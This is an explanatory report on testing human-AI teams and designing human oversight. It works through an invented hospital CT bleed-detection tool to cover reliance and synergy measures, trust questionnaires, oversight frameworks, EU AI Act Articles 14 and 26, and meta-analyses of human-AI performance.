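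The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's guidebook for developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), followed in February. Its foreword lists human systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things that developers must test early to avoid expensive rework. By that standard, a hospital that first tries the CT tool with radiologists in the week before launch is testing too late.

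A third document, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that have few or no human operators. Measures of teamwork are less useful for these systems because the machine may have nobody to coordinate with during the mission.

Comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible for many AI components", according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, on the February guidebook. Evaluators will therefore have to describe a system's capabilities, limitations and risks beyond the conditions they tested. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, argue that the department should treat testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life, rather than as a single event. Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to agents as well, as in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic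 AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

For the hospital, a continuing process might mean a half-day session with four or five radiologists after every major software update. A session this size is too small to detect a slight fall in accuracy, but it could easily reveal that people no longer understand a label.

### Does the radiologist follow good advice and reject bad advice?

Suppose the hospital measures performance on 200 old scans, half of which contain a confirmed bleed. For each scan, a radiologist records a first answer without the tool, sees the tool's output, then records a final answer. The table gives invented results, pooled across all the radiologists.

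| Radiologist's first answer | Tool's answer | Scans | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 158 | 158 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **176** |

The two middle rows, where the radiologist and the tool disagreed, are the ones that reveal how people use the tool's advice. Advice is helpful if the radiologist was wrong and the tool was right, and harmful if it was the other way round. That gives two measures of appropriate reliance:

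Helpful advice accepted = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice = 15 ÷ 20 = **75%**

Harmful advice rejected = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice = 3 ÷ 12 = **25%**

Both figures are needed to judge reliance. A radiologist who always followed the tool would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The radiologists in this example followed three quarters of the helpful advice, but they rejected only a quarter of the harmful advice and followed the rest. They therefore followed the tool equally often whether it was right or wrong, and gained from it only because it gave more helpful advice than harmful advice.

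Neither measure covers the ten scans that both the person and the machine got wrong. Better decisions about when to rely on the machine can't correct those errors. This is the problem of correlated errors that the National Academies committee described.

The procedure has two weaknesses. A radiologist who changes an answer may have spotted the bleed on a second look and not because of the tool's advice. The hospital can check this by having a comparison group look twice without seeing the tool's output. The procedure also differs from a real night shift, where radiologists would not write down an answer before seeing what the tool had flagged. A more realistic test would have some radiologists use the tool from the start and others work without it. But then the hospital would not know what those with the tool would have answered alone, so it could not calculate the two shares. It may need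 both kinds of test.

### Is the team better than its better member?

*Synergy* is the team's performance minus that of the person or the machine alone, whichever is better. In the table, the radiologists' first answers were right on 170 scans (85%), the tool's on 178 (89%) and the final answers on 176 (88%).

Synergy = team − better of the two alone = 88% − 89% = **−1 percentage point**

The tool improved the radiologists' accuracy by three points, but the team was still slightly less accurate than the tool alone. This shortfall, called negative synergy, is common in experiments. A hospital that compared the radiologists only with their own earlier performance would miss it and declare the tool a complete success.

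The table also shows that the team could have answered 190 scans correctly, or 95%, for a synergy of six points, if the radiologists had always chosen the right answer when they and the tool disagreed. They could not tell when to trust the tool over their own judgment. The designers could work on this, perhaps by displaying a warning on the kinds of scan that the tool tends to misread.

A negative result would not justify removing the radiologist. The tool can't handle children's scans or phone a surgeon, and a test set that leaves out the tool's known problem cases makes it look better than it is. A difference of one percentage point is also only two scans, which could easily be chance, so the hospital would need many more scans to be confident that the team was worse.

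The result also depends on the measure used. A hospital that cared mostly about speed could calculate synergy from the time it takes to report a bleed, and might get the opposite answer.

### Better at telling, or just quicker to raise the alarm?

Signal detection theory separates a radiologist's ability to recognise bleeds from their willingness to report them. Plain accuracy doesn't show which of the two has changed, and it gives a missed bleed and a false alarm equal weight.

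The theory assumes that every scan gives the reader some amount of evidence for a bleed. Scans with a bleed give more on average, but the two groups overlap, because a faint bleed can look much like a normal scan. The reader sets a threshold and reports a bleed whenever the evidence exceeds it. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. *Response bias*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for something else, the share of real cases that a test detects.)

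Testers can calculate both from the hit rate, which is the share of bleeds that the reader reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clear scans on which the reader wrongly reports one:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher *d′* means the reader is better at telling bleeds from clear scans. A positive *c* means the reader is reluctant to report a bleed, and a negative *c* means the reader reports one readily.

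In the invented data, the radiologists working alone found 80 of the 100 bleeds and raised false alarms on 10 of the 100 clear scans. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, their *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and their *c* is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The table shows the same calculation for the tool, for the team and for a second group of radiologists who tried a new display with louder alerts.

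| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 80% | 10% | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Tool alone | 88% | 10% | 89% | 2.46 | 0.05 |
| Radiologists with the tool | 86% | 10% | 88% | 2.36 | 0.10 |
| Radiologists with the tool and new display | 92% | 22% | 85% | 2.18 | −0.32 |

With the new display, *d′* is almost the same as for radiologists with no tool, so the display barely improved their ability to tell scans with a bleed from scans without one. The louder alerts mostly lowered the radiologists' threshold for reporting a bleed, so they found more bleeds but also raised more than twice as many false alarms. A report that gave only the hit rate would make the display look impressive. The hospital might still accept the extra false alarms, since a missed bleed can kill and a false alarm usually leads to a second look.

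A test set with 50% bleeds also has a higher share of bleeds than a normal night. If only one scan in ten contained a bleed and the rates stayed the same, the team's accuracy would be 89.6% and the tool's 89.8%, so the gap would shrink from one percentage point to 0.2. But the rates might change, because people tend to report fewer cases when cases are rare. A realistic mix would avoid this problem, but the radiologists would have to read 1,000 scans to see 100 bleeds.

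### A centre for measuring calibrated trust

The calculations measure what people do. Before the Defense Department relies on people's judgement in battle, it also wants to know how far they trust the system. In 2023 it set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) with the Software Engineering Institute. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* described the centre as a pilot that would bring in partners from industry and elsewhere in government. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The centre was to develop them, along with methods for producing evidence that a system is safe and reliable.

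Its main publication is a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues, dated 11 April 2025. According to second-hand notes in *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), the guidebook covers how to develop, test, evaluate, verify and validate lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine-learning models, including the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. Its companion documents include a design framework for human-machine teaming and the April 2024 testing guidance.

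As quoted in *Expanded Vocabulary Research*, the guidebook defines calibrated trust as a process in which people work towards placing "an appropriate amount of trust in machine intelligence", given its strengths and weaknesses. Most definitions treat it as a state that a person has or hasn't reached. Under the guidebook's definition, testers have to follow trust over time instead of measuring it once, since a radiologist whose trust was well calibrated in March may be relying on the tool too much by June.

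The centre focuses on weapons, so its tests with live ammunition would be of little use to a hospital, but its definitions would still apply.

### Why questionnaires measure trust poorly

Trust is an attitude, and the usual way to measure it is to ask people to rate statements such as "I can rely on the system". This is inexpensive, but Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* that answers can be inaccurate and that people may give the ones they think others want to hear. For example, a radiologist whose head of department bought the CT tool has a reason to overstate their trust in it.

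Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to whether the system deserves it. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues in which performance and reliability predicted trust in AI, but so did a humanlike appearance or manner, the user's culture and gender, and the length of the relationship. If the vendor gave the CT tool a friendly voice, its trust score might go up even though it still missed as many bleeds. Testers therefore have to compare the score with what the system can do to tell whether trust is calibrated.

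*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire that CaTE's Army partner wrote with help from experienced soldiers at West Point. The researchers thought that general questionnaires missed what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle. Theirs had ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false items and short written answers. Some questions compared the AI with a "battle buddy", for example in providing covering fire or avoiding harm to its own side.

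Mezzacappa and colleagues collected questionnaire data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which questions people answered in similar ways. If the questionnaire measured trust cleanly, these groups of questions should have made sense as aspects of trust. Three of the four groups were understandable, covering whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that pointed in the negative direction. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed confusing questions, including some that asked about two things at once.

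The analysis used 67 soldiers across three events, which is a small sample for this method even though many filled in the questionnaire more than once. The odd fourth group might disappear in a larger sample. Still, the first attempt did not produce a clean measure even with expert help and real soldiers using real equipment, so a hospital that quickly writes ten questions of its own will probably do worse.

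A questionnaire should also be sensitive, meaning that its score changes when trust changes. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that surveys written for human teams or for ordinary automation may miss what is specific to teams of people and autonomous agents. Sensitivity could be tested as part of an event like the Army live-fire exercise in which Mezzacappa and colleagues assigned 18 soldiers to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. A sensitive questionnaire should give lower scores in the group with the worst drone. The exercise ended when all three drones broke, and the researchers were still analysing their data when they published.

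*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. The single question would be more practical in busy hospitals, because a radiologist can answer it many times in a shift. However, the result doesn't establish that any of the three measures trust, since a score can respond to errors and still reflect annoyance more than trust.

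Some evidence suggests that self-reports of trust can match behaviour. Hartzler, a researcher at the defence company CAE USA, describes a measure that people answer while they work. High ratings on it were associated with more of the behaviour that indicates high trust. However, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a study of crews operating a simulated robotic ground vehicle, found that self-reports and performance ratings did not fully capture the trust relationship within a team, and recommended using several methods together. The two findings are compatible if people can report their trust fairly well in the moment but summarise it badly afterwards.

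The hospital could ask the radiologists a single question after each of the 200 test scans, "How far would you rely on the tool for this scan?", and compare their answers with the tool's results. Suppose the average answer is 4.1 out of 5 when the tool is right and 4.0 when it is wrong. A conventional questionnaire would show only that trust is high. The comparison would show that the radiologists trust the tool almost as much when it is wrong, which fits with their rejecting only three of its twelve harmful suggestions.

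## How is human oversight designed, and what does the law require?

If radiologists accept most of the CT tool's harmful suggestions, as they did in the invented test, a hospital can't rely on them as its only safeguard. Somebody also has to look for patterns across hundreds of scans, and somebody needs the power to restrict the tool or switch it off. Gaube and colleagues, 20 researchers from fields such as computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, have a detailed plan for arranging this work. They did the groundwork at a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in summer 2025.

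### What counts as oversight

According to Gaube and colleagues, the people assigned to monitor and intervene must mitigate the risks of a specific use "sufficiently", so some risk can remain. Overseers intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Several people, departments or organisations often share the work, and each needs explicit tasks.

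Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm:

- **Handover:** people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A radiologist would put the queue in order by hand when the CT tool crashes.
- **Error detection:** people recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** people override the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, ideally so well that the team beats its better member.

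The hospital should decide early whether it is aiming for handover or synergy, because they need different preparation. Handover requires a reliable alarm and staff who can still sort a queue without help, while synergy requires radiologists who can tell when the tool is wrong. The radiologists in the invented test could probably have managed a handover, but they did not achieve synergy.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

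*Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs while there is still time to prevent harm. In the hospital, the radiologist who reads the scan provides it. *Systemic oversight* uses data from many cases, over days or weeks, to prevent future harm. Senior radiologists, safety teams and the system's designers might discover that the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients, a pattern nobody could see from a single scan. They can then have the model retrained, redesign the alerts or change how staff work.

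*Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that the vendor retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues define this as real-time monitoring, but their CT example uses periodic audits and reviews after serious incidents. The example is more realistic, since an auditor has no reason to monitor scans in real time. The overseers in the example also include outside regulators and accreditation bodies, so the hospital can't fill every role itself.

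The task layer and the oversight layer each consist of a task, technology, people and an organisation. People are optional in the task layer, because a fully automated system may not have any, and technology is optional in the oversight layer.

### From a warning sign to an intervention

All overseers follow the same cycle. They monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether and how to intervene, carry out any intervention, and then monitor again to see whether it worked.

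Suppose a radiologist notices that the CT tool has failed to flag two obvious bleeds. Other patients in the queue may be in danger, so the radiologist stops relying on the tool's ordering of the queue, looks quickly through every waiting scan and files a report. The report starts a new cycle in the systemic layer. The clinical safety officer finds that both scans came from a scanner whose software changed on Monday, and that the tool missed more bleeds in a sample of that scanner's other scans. The officer suspends the tool for that scanner, informs the vendor and keeps checking the other scanner.

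This only works if the radiologist files the report. If they correct the two diagnoses but tell nobody, those two patients are protected but the fault remains. The hospital should make reporting quick, perhaps with a button that appears whenever someone overrides the tool.

### What overseers need

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to act. They identify three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. The table adds an invented example of how each precondition can fail.

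| Precondition | Meaning | How the hospital could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The right cues reach the overseer in time | Nobody tells the safety officer about bleeds that surgeons find later |
| Information detection | The overseer notices the cues | The chart of missed bleeds is on the fourth page of a dashboard |
| Information interpretation | The overseer understands what the cues mean | The officer takes a fall in alerts for a fall in bleeds |
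| Oversight capability | The overseer has the authority, skill, willingness and awareness to act, and can coordinate with others | Nobody on the night shift may suspend the tool |
| Intervention feasibility | An action is available that would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost | Suspending the tool would leave one radiologist with 60 unsorted scans |

A hospital can use the table to identify what needs fixing. If the safety officer never hears about confirmed misses, a better dashboard or more authority won't help. Feasibility is easy to overlook because it includes the disruption that intervening causes. Staff will hesitate to use even a working off switch if the hospital has no plan for the queue.

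### The template for the CT tool

To put the framework into practice, Gaube and colleagues wrote a template for documenting oversight. A team describes the task layer, then the oversight layer, then the steps in the cycle for each kind of oversight. It can skip parts irrelevant to its role. The earlier description of the context of use covers most of the hospital's task layer, so the next table condenses the rest of their radiology example.

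| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the current patient | Find repeated errors, drift and disruption to the work | Enforce device regulation, professional standards and contracts |
| People | The reporting radiologist | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| Tools | Highlighted regions and confidence scores | Dashboards, audit logs, replays of past cases | Audit trails, certificates, reports of adverse events |
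| How the tools fail | Misleading highlights; scans that never reach the AI server | Missing records; averages that hide serious errors | Late reports; data that nobody can trace between systems |
| Monitor | Continuously | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At set audits, and after serious incidents |
| Assess risk | How likely and how severe is harm to this patient? | How widespread, lasting and serious is the problem? | Does it breach the approved use or exceed the allowable risk? |
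| Decide | By professional judgement, with fixed rules for critical findings | Through a safety board or similar body | By formal legal procedure |
| Intervene | Override, change the queue, get a second opinion, alert other teams | Retrain, redesign alerts, limit the tool's use or suspend it | Demand retraining, restrict approval or withdraw it |
| How oversight fails | Automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure | Staff get used to a fault, or each assumes that someone else is handling it | Rules lag behind or are too general for the clinic |

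The last row is particularly useful because it covers failures in the oversight itself. The example doesn't give numerical thresholds, such as how large a cluster of overrides should trigger a systemic review. The hospital would have to add its own rule, for example a review within 24 hours of any two missed bleeds in the same week.

### Trials in four domains

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the CT case. Small groups of co-authors who knew each field completed it. In the hiring case, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and filling in the template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The team concluded that the roles needed to be clearer.

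In the insulin case, the device adjusts a patient's insulin by itself, even during sleep. The real-time overseer is usually the patient, but sometimes a parent or a school nurse. Part of the patient's job is to notice symptoms, such as shakiness or sweating, that contradict the readings. The group working on this case described real-time and systemic oversight but left out the compliance layer, although medical-device authorities heavily regulate these products. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left the four cases inconsistent to show that teams can adapt the template.

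They present the exercise as a test of feasibility and practical value. It shows that experts in very different fields can complete the template and that doing so can reveal a gap. But these experts had helped create the template, and the exercise did not compare it with an ordinary risk assessment. The exercise also did not measure errors or harm, so it is still unknown whether the framework reduces harm, which is its own standard of success.

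### Four conditions for an effective overseer

An organisation can fill in every box of the template and still appoint someone who can't do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, therefore start with the person. They argue that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
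- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Their knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use the position to do harm.

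Causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues sum this up as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions", though they warn against treating it as a legal definition of responsibility. If a radiologist could not have known that the tool had failed, the hospital would have no moral basis for blaming them. Overseers seem to feel this themselves. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

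Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers, from the system's design to fatigue and time pressure. Accountability can do both. People who expect to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but they may also let a doubtful output stand if they have to file a report after every override. This is another reason for the hospital to keep its override report to one click.

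Role conflict is harder to fix. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI system's ratings. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to be both user and overseer, like the night radiologist. If the hospital judges radiologists by how fast they report, checking the tool carefully makes them look worse. With only one radiologist on duty, the hospital can't separate the roles, but it can stop judging radiologists by speed and have a colleague audit some scans. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, although designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions.

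Gaube and colleagues define oversight more broadly than Sterz and colleagues. They include monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions under systemic oversight, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat these as extra duties that an overseer may have, not as part of oversight. The broader definition suits the hospital better, since a radiologist who sees one scan at a time will probably not notice drift.

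The two teams also judge effectiveness differently. Gaube and colleagues look for a reduction in harm, which a hospital may take years to measure if serious harm is rare. The hospital can check Sterz and colleagues' four conditions before launch, for instance by asking the night staff to suspend the tool in a drill. However, Sterz and colleagues do not say how much power or knowledge is enough, so passing the check would not prove that patients are safer.

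### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

The EU AI Act places duties on *providers*, such as the company that develops and sells the CT tool, and on *deployers*, such as the hospital that uses it. Its human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as many medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring.

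Under paragraph 1 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This includes giving it suitable interface tools.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For the CT tool, such misuse might include emergency doctors acting on a flag before the radiologist has reported.

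Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider would build in a "not analysed" label, and the hospital would carry out a monthly audit of missed bleeds.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

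- **(a) Understand and monitor the system.** Overseers must be able to grasp its capacities and limitations and detect anomalies. The vendor would have to tell radiologists that the tool misses faint bleeds.
- **(b) Stay aware of automation bias.** This matters most for systems that inform human decisions, as the CT tool does.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A radiologist should know whether a score of 30% means that three in ten such scans contain a bleed.
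- **(d) Decide against it.** Overseers must be able to leave the system unused in any situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **(e) Intervene or stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For the CT tool, a half-sorted queue would not be safe, so stopping it should restore the order in which the scans arrived and tell the staff that this has happened.

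Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. No other part of Article 14 sets a minimum number of people or requires anyone to check a result before it is used.

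Sterz and colleagues criticise paragraph 4 as "a loose collection of items". The requirement for a stop button is concrete, but the duty to enable understanding is vague. The list names automation bias but not exhaustion or poor motivation. It also leaves out the system's inputs. A radiologist might interpret a low score correctly and still not know that the tool had received only half the images.

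### Article 26: what the deployer must do

Article 26(1) requires the hospital to use the tool according to the vendor's instructions. Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

The article covers more than the choice of people. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists duties to monitor the system, ensure data quality and, if there is a risk, inform others and suspend use. The hospital therefore has to arrange some of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, as well as a radiologist at the screen. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which explains the Act's purpose but is not binding, also says that people should be able to address a system's impacts "over the system's lifecycle".

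Many organisations may underestimate how much evidence of oversight they need. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams asked for proof tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has authority on paper, but not that they have the necessary competence, training or support. The hospital would be better off with training records, a written power to suspend the tool and protected hours for the safety officer's reviews.

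### When do these duties apply?

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses under Annex III, such as hiring
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices

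The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date could significantly raise costs.

If the fictional hospital is in the EU, the later date probably applies to its CT tool because it is a medical device. But Annex III also covers emergency patient triage systems, so the vendor should get advice on whether sorting urgent scans falls under the earlier date.

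The amendment affects which systems Articles 14 and 26 cover, though it leaves their wording unchanged. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so if the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the CT tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor could therefore have a reason to delay a significant redesign, even one that would make oversight easier.

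Article 14 may also apply only in part to some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that the AI Act's requirements can be limited. The Commission can limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the hospital's duties under Article 26 would remain.

Article 4 sets a more general duty, which has become weaker. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. The hospital's overseers will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

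### The draft European standard

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The standard for human oversight is the draft prEN 18229-3, the third part of a European "AI trustworthiness framework". A working group of the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is responsible for it. The entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

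StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft standard's contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it should help the CT tool's vendor more than the hospital. It is not specific to any sector, and a standard that has to suit both hiring software and medical devices is unlikely to specify how many missed bleeds should lead to a suspension.

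After an enquiry, the committee must address the comments before the standards bodies can adopt a final text. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), adopted standards create a presumption that a company complies with the matching duties once they appear in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a vendor can use the draft as guidance but can't claim that presumption.

Even the final standard may not settle what effective oversight is. Sterz and colleagues point out that courts would still have to examine whether a particular design meets the overall requirement in Article 14. They worry that standards bodies, guided only by the vague list in paragraph 4, could write standards that don't withstand legal scrutiny. They wrote this in 2024, well before the draft came out, so their concern is a reason to read the draft critically, but they were not assessing the draft itself.

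### Must oversight work, or only be possible?

The table compares the two articles with the four conditions. It partly follows the comparison by Sterz and colleagues.

| Condition | Article 14, for the provider | Article 26, for the deployer | What the articles leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ways to override, reverse and stop | Authority | Whether an override comes soon enough to help |
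| Epistemic access | Understanding, monitoring and interpretation | Competence and training | How much understanding is enough; what to tell overseers about inputs |
| Self-control | Freedom to reject the output; awareness of automation bias | Support | Fatigue, boredom and workload |
| Fitting intentions | No direct requirement | No direct requirement | Targets and incentives that discourage intervention |

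Read literally, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively and that the provider enable them to do certain things. Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" as a minimum standard under which the measures must be capable of reducing the risks. On their reading, an off switch that nobody can reach in time would not comply. This is stricter than accepting any off switch, but it still tests what the measures can do rather than what overseers achieve.

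It is reasonable to stop there for providers, because the vendor can't control how many scans the hospital gives each radiologist or whether anyone reads the safety reports. It would be unfair to hold the vendor liable for every error a tired radiologist missed.

The deployer could close this gap, but Article 26 mostly specifies what the hospital must put in place. The word "necessary" could strengthen the duty. If it means whatever effective oversight requires, a trained radiologist who has 40 seconds per scan and takes ten calls an hour lacks the necessary support. If it means only a suitable qualification and a formal right to override, the same arrangement might comply. The first reading better fits the purpose of reducing risk, but courts haven't been able to rule on the question because the duties don't apply yet.

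Neither article requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch the system's errors. The hospital in the invented test could train its radiologists, give them an override button and warn them about automation bias, and they might still accept most of the tool's harmful suggestions. A regulator could question whether such oversight was effective but would struggle to prove that it wasn't. Gaube and colleagues observe that compliance criteria are hard to turn into tests and that standard evaluation methods may be inadequate.

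The hospital can set a stricter rule than the law does. Its contract could require the vendor to test each major version with ordinary night staff, and to report both the tool's accuracy and the share of its harmful advice that staff reject. The hospital could then refuse a version that made its radiologists worse at catching errors, even if the tool had become more accurate.

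## Does human oversight catch the machine's errors?

The hospital's contract clause on rejected advice is worth having only if ordinary radiologists can catch a fair share of the tool's errors. In experiments, people usually catch some errors and miss many. They also overrule the machine when it is right, so both habits count towards the result:

Gain over the machine alone = (machine's error rate × share of its errors that people correct) − (machine's accuracy × share of its right answers that people spoil)

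In the invented test of 200 scans, the radiologists corrected three of the CT tool's 22 errors but changed five of its 178 right answers to wrong ones. The corrections raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and the new errors lowered it by 2.5, so the team was one point less accurate than the tool alone.

A more accurate machine is harder for a human overseer to improve on. If the machine were right 99% of the time, a radiologist who corrected half of its errors would raise accuracy by half a percentage point, but wrongly changing one in 200 of its right answers would cancel nearly all of that gain.

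### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine results measured on different scales, the analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

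On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the radiologist does with the CT tool.

When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 results involved creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, and that an AI system can do the routine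 part at least as well as a person.

Relative ability mattered even more. Combinations beat both parties when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and fell short of the AI when it was better than people (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, with these results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
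| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight of individual decisions works worst where the AI is better at the task than the overseer, and AI has been overtaking people at many tasks.

Results varied widely around the average, and almost none of that variation was due to sampling chance. The analysis also left out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, and it covered only the aspects of performance that researchers chose to measure. A hospital might keep a radiologist because its tool can't handle children's scans, and these experiments did not test that reason.

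### Has better AI changed the result?

Early signs suggested that the shortfall might be shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Almost none of the studies had been in the first analysis, yet the pattern was similar.

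| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

The last figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second AI model from another family check more, but they regard their own review as a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

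Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found a difference in the same direction, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. These findings are correlations, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

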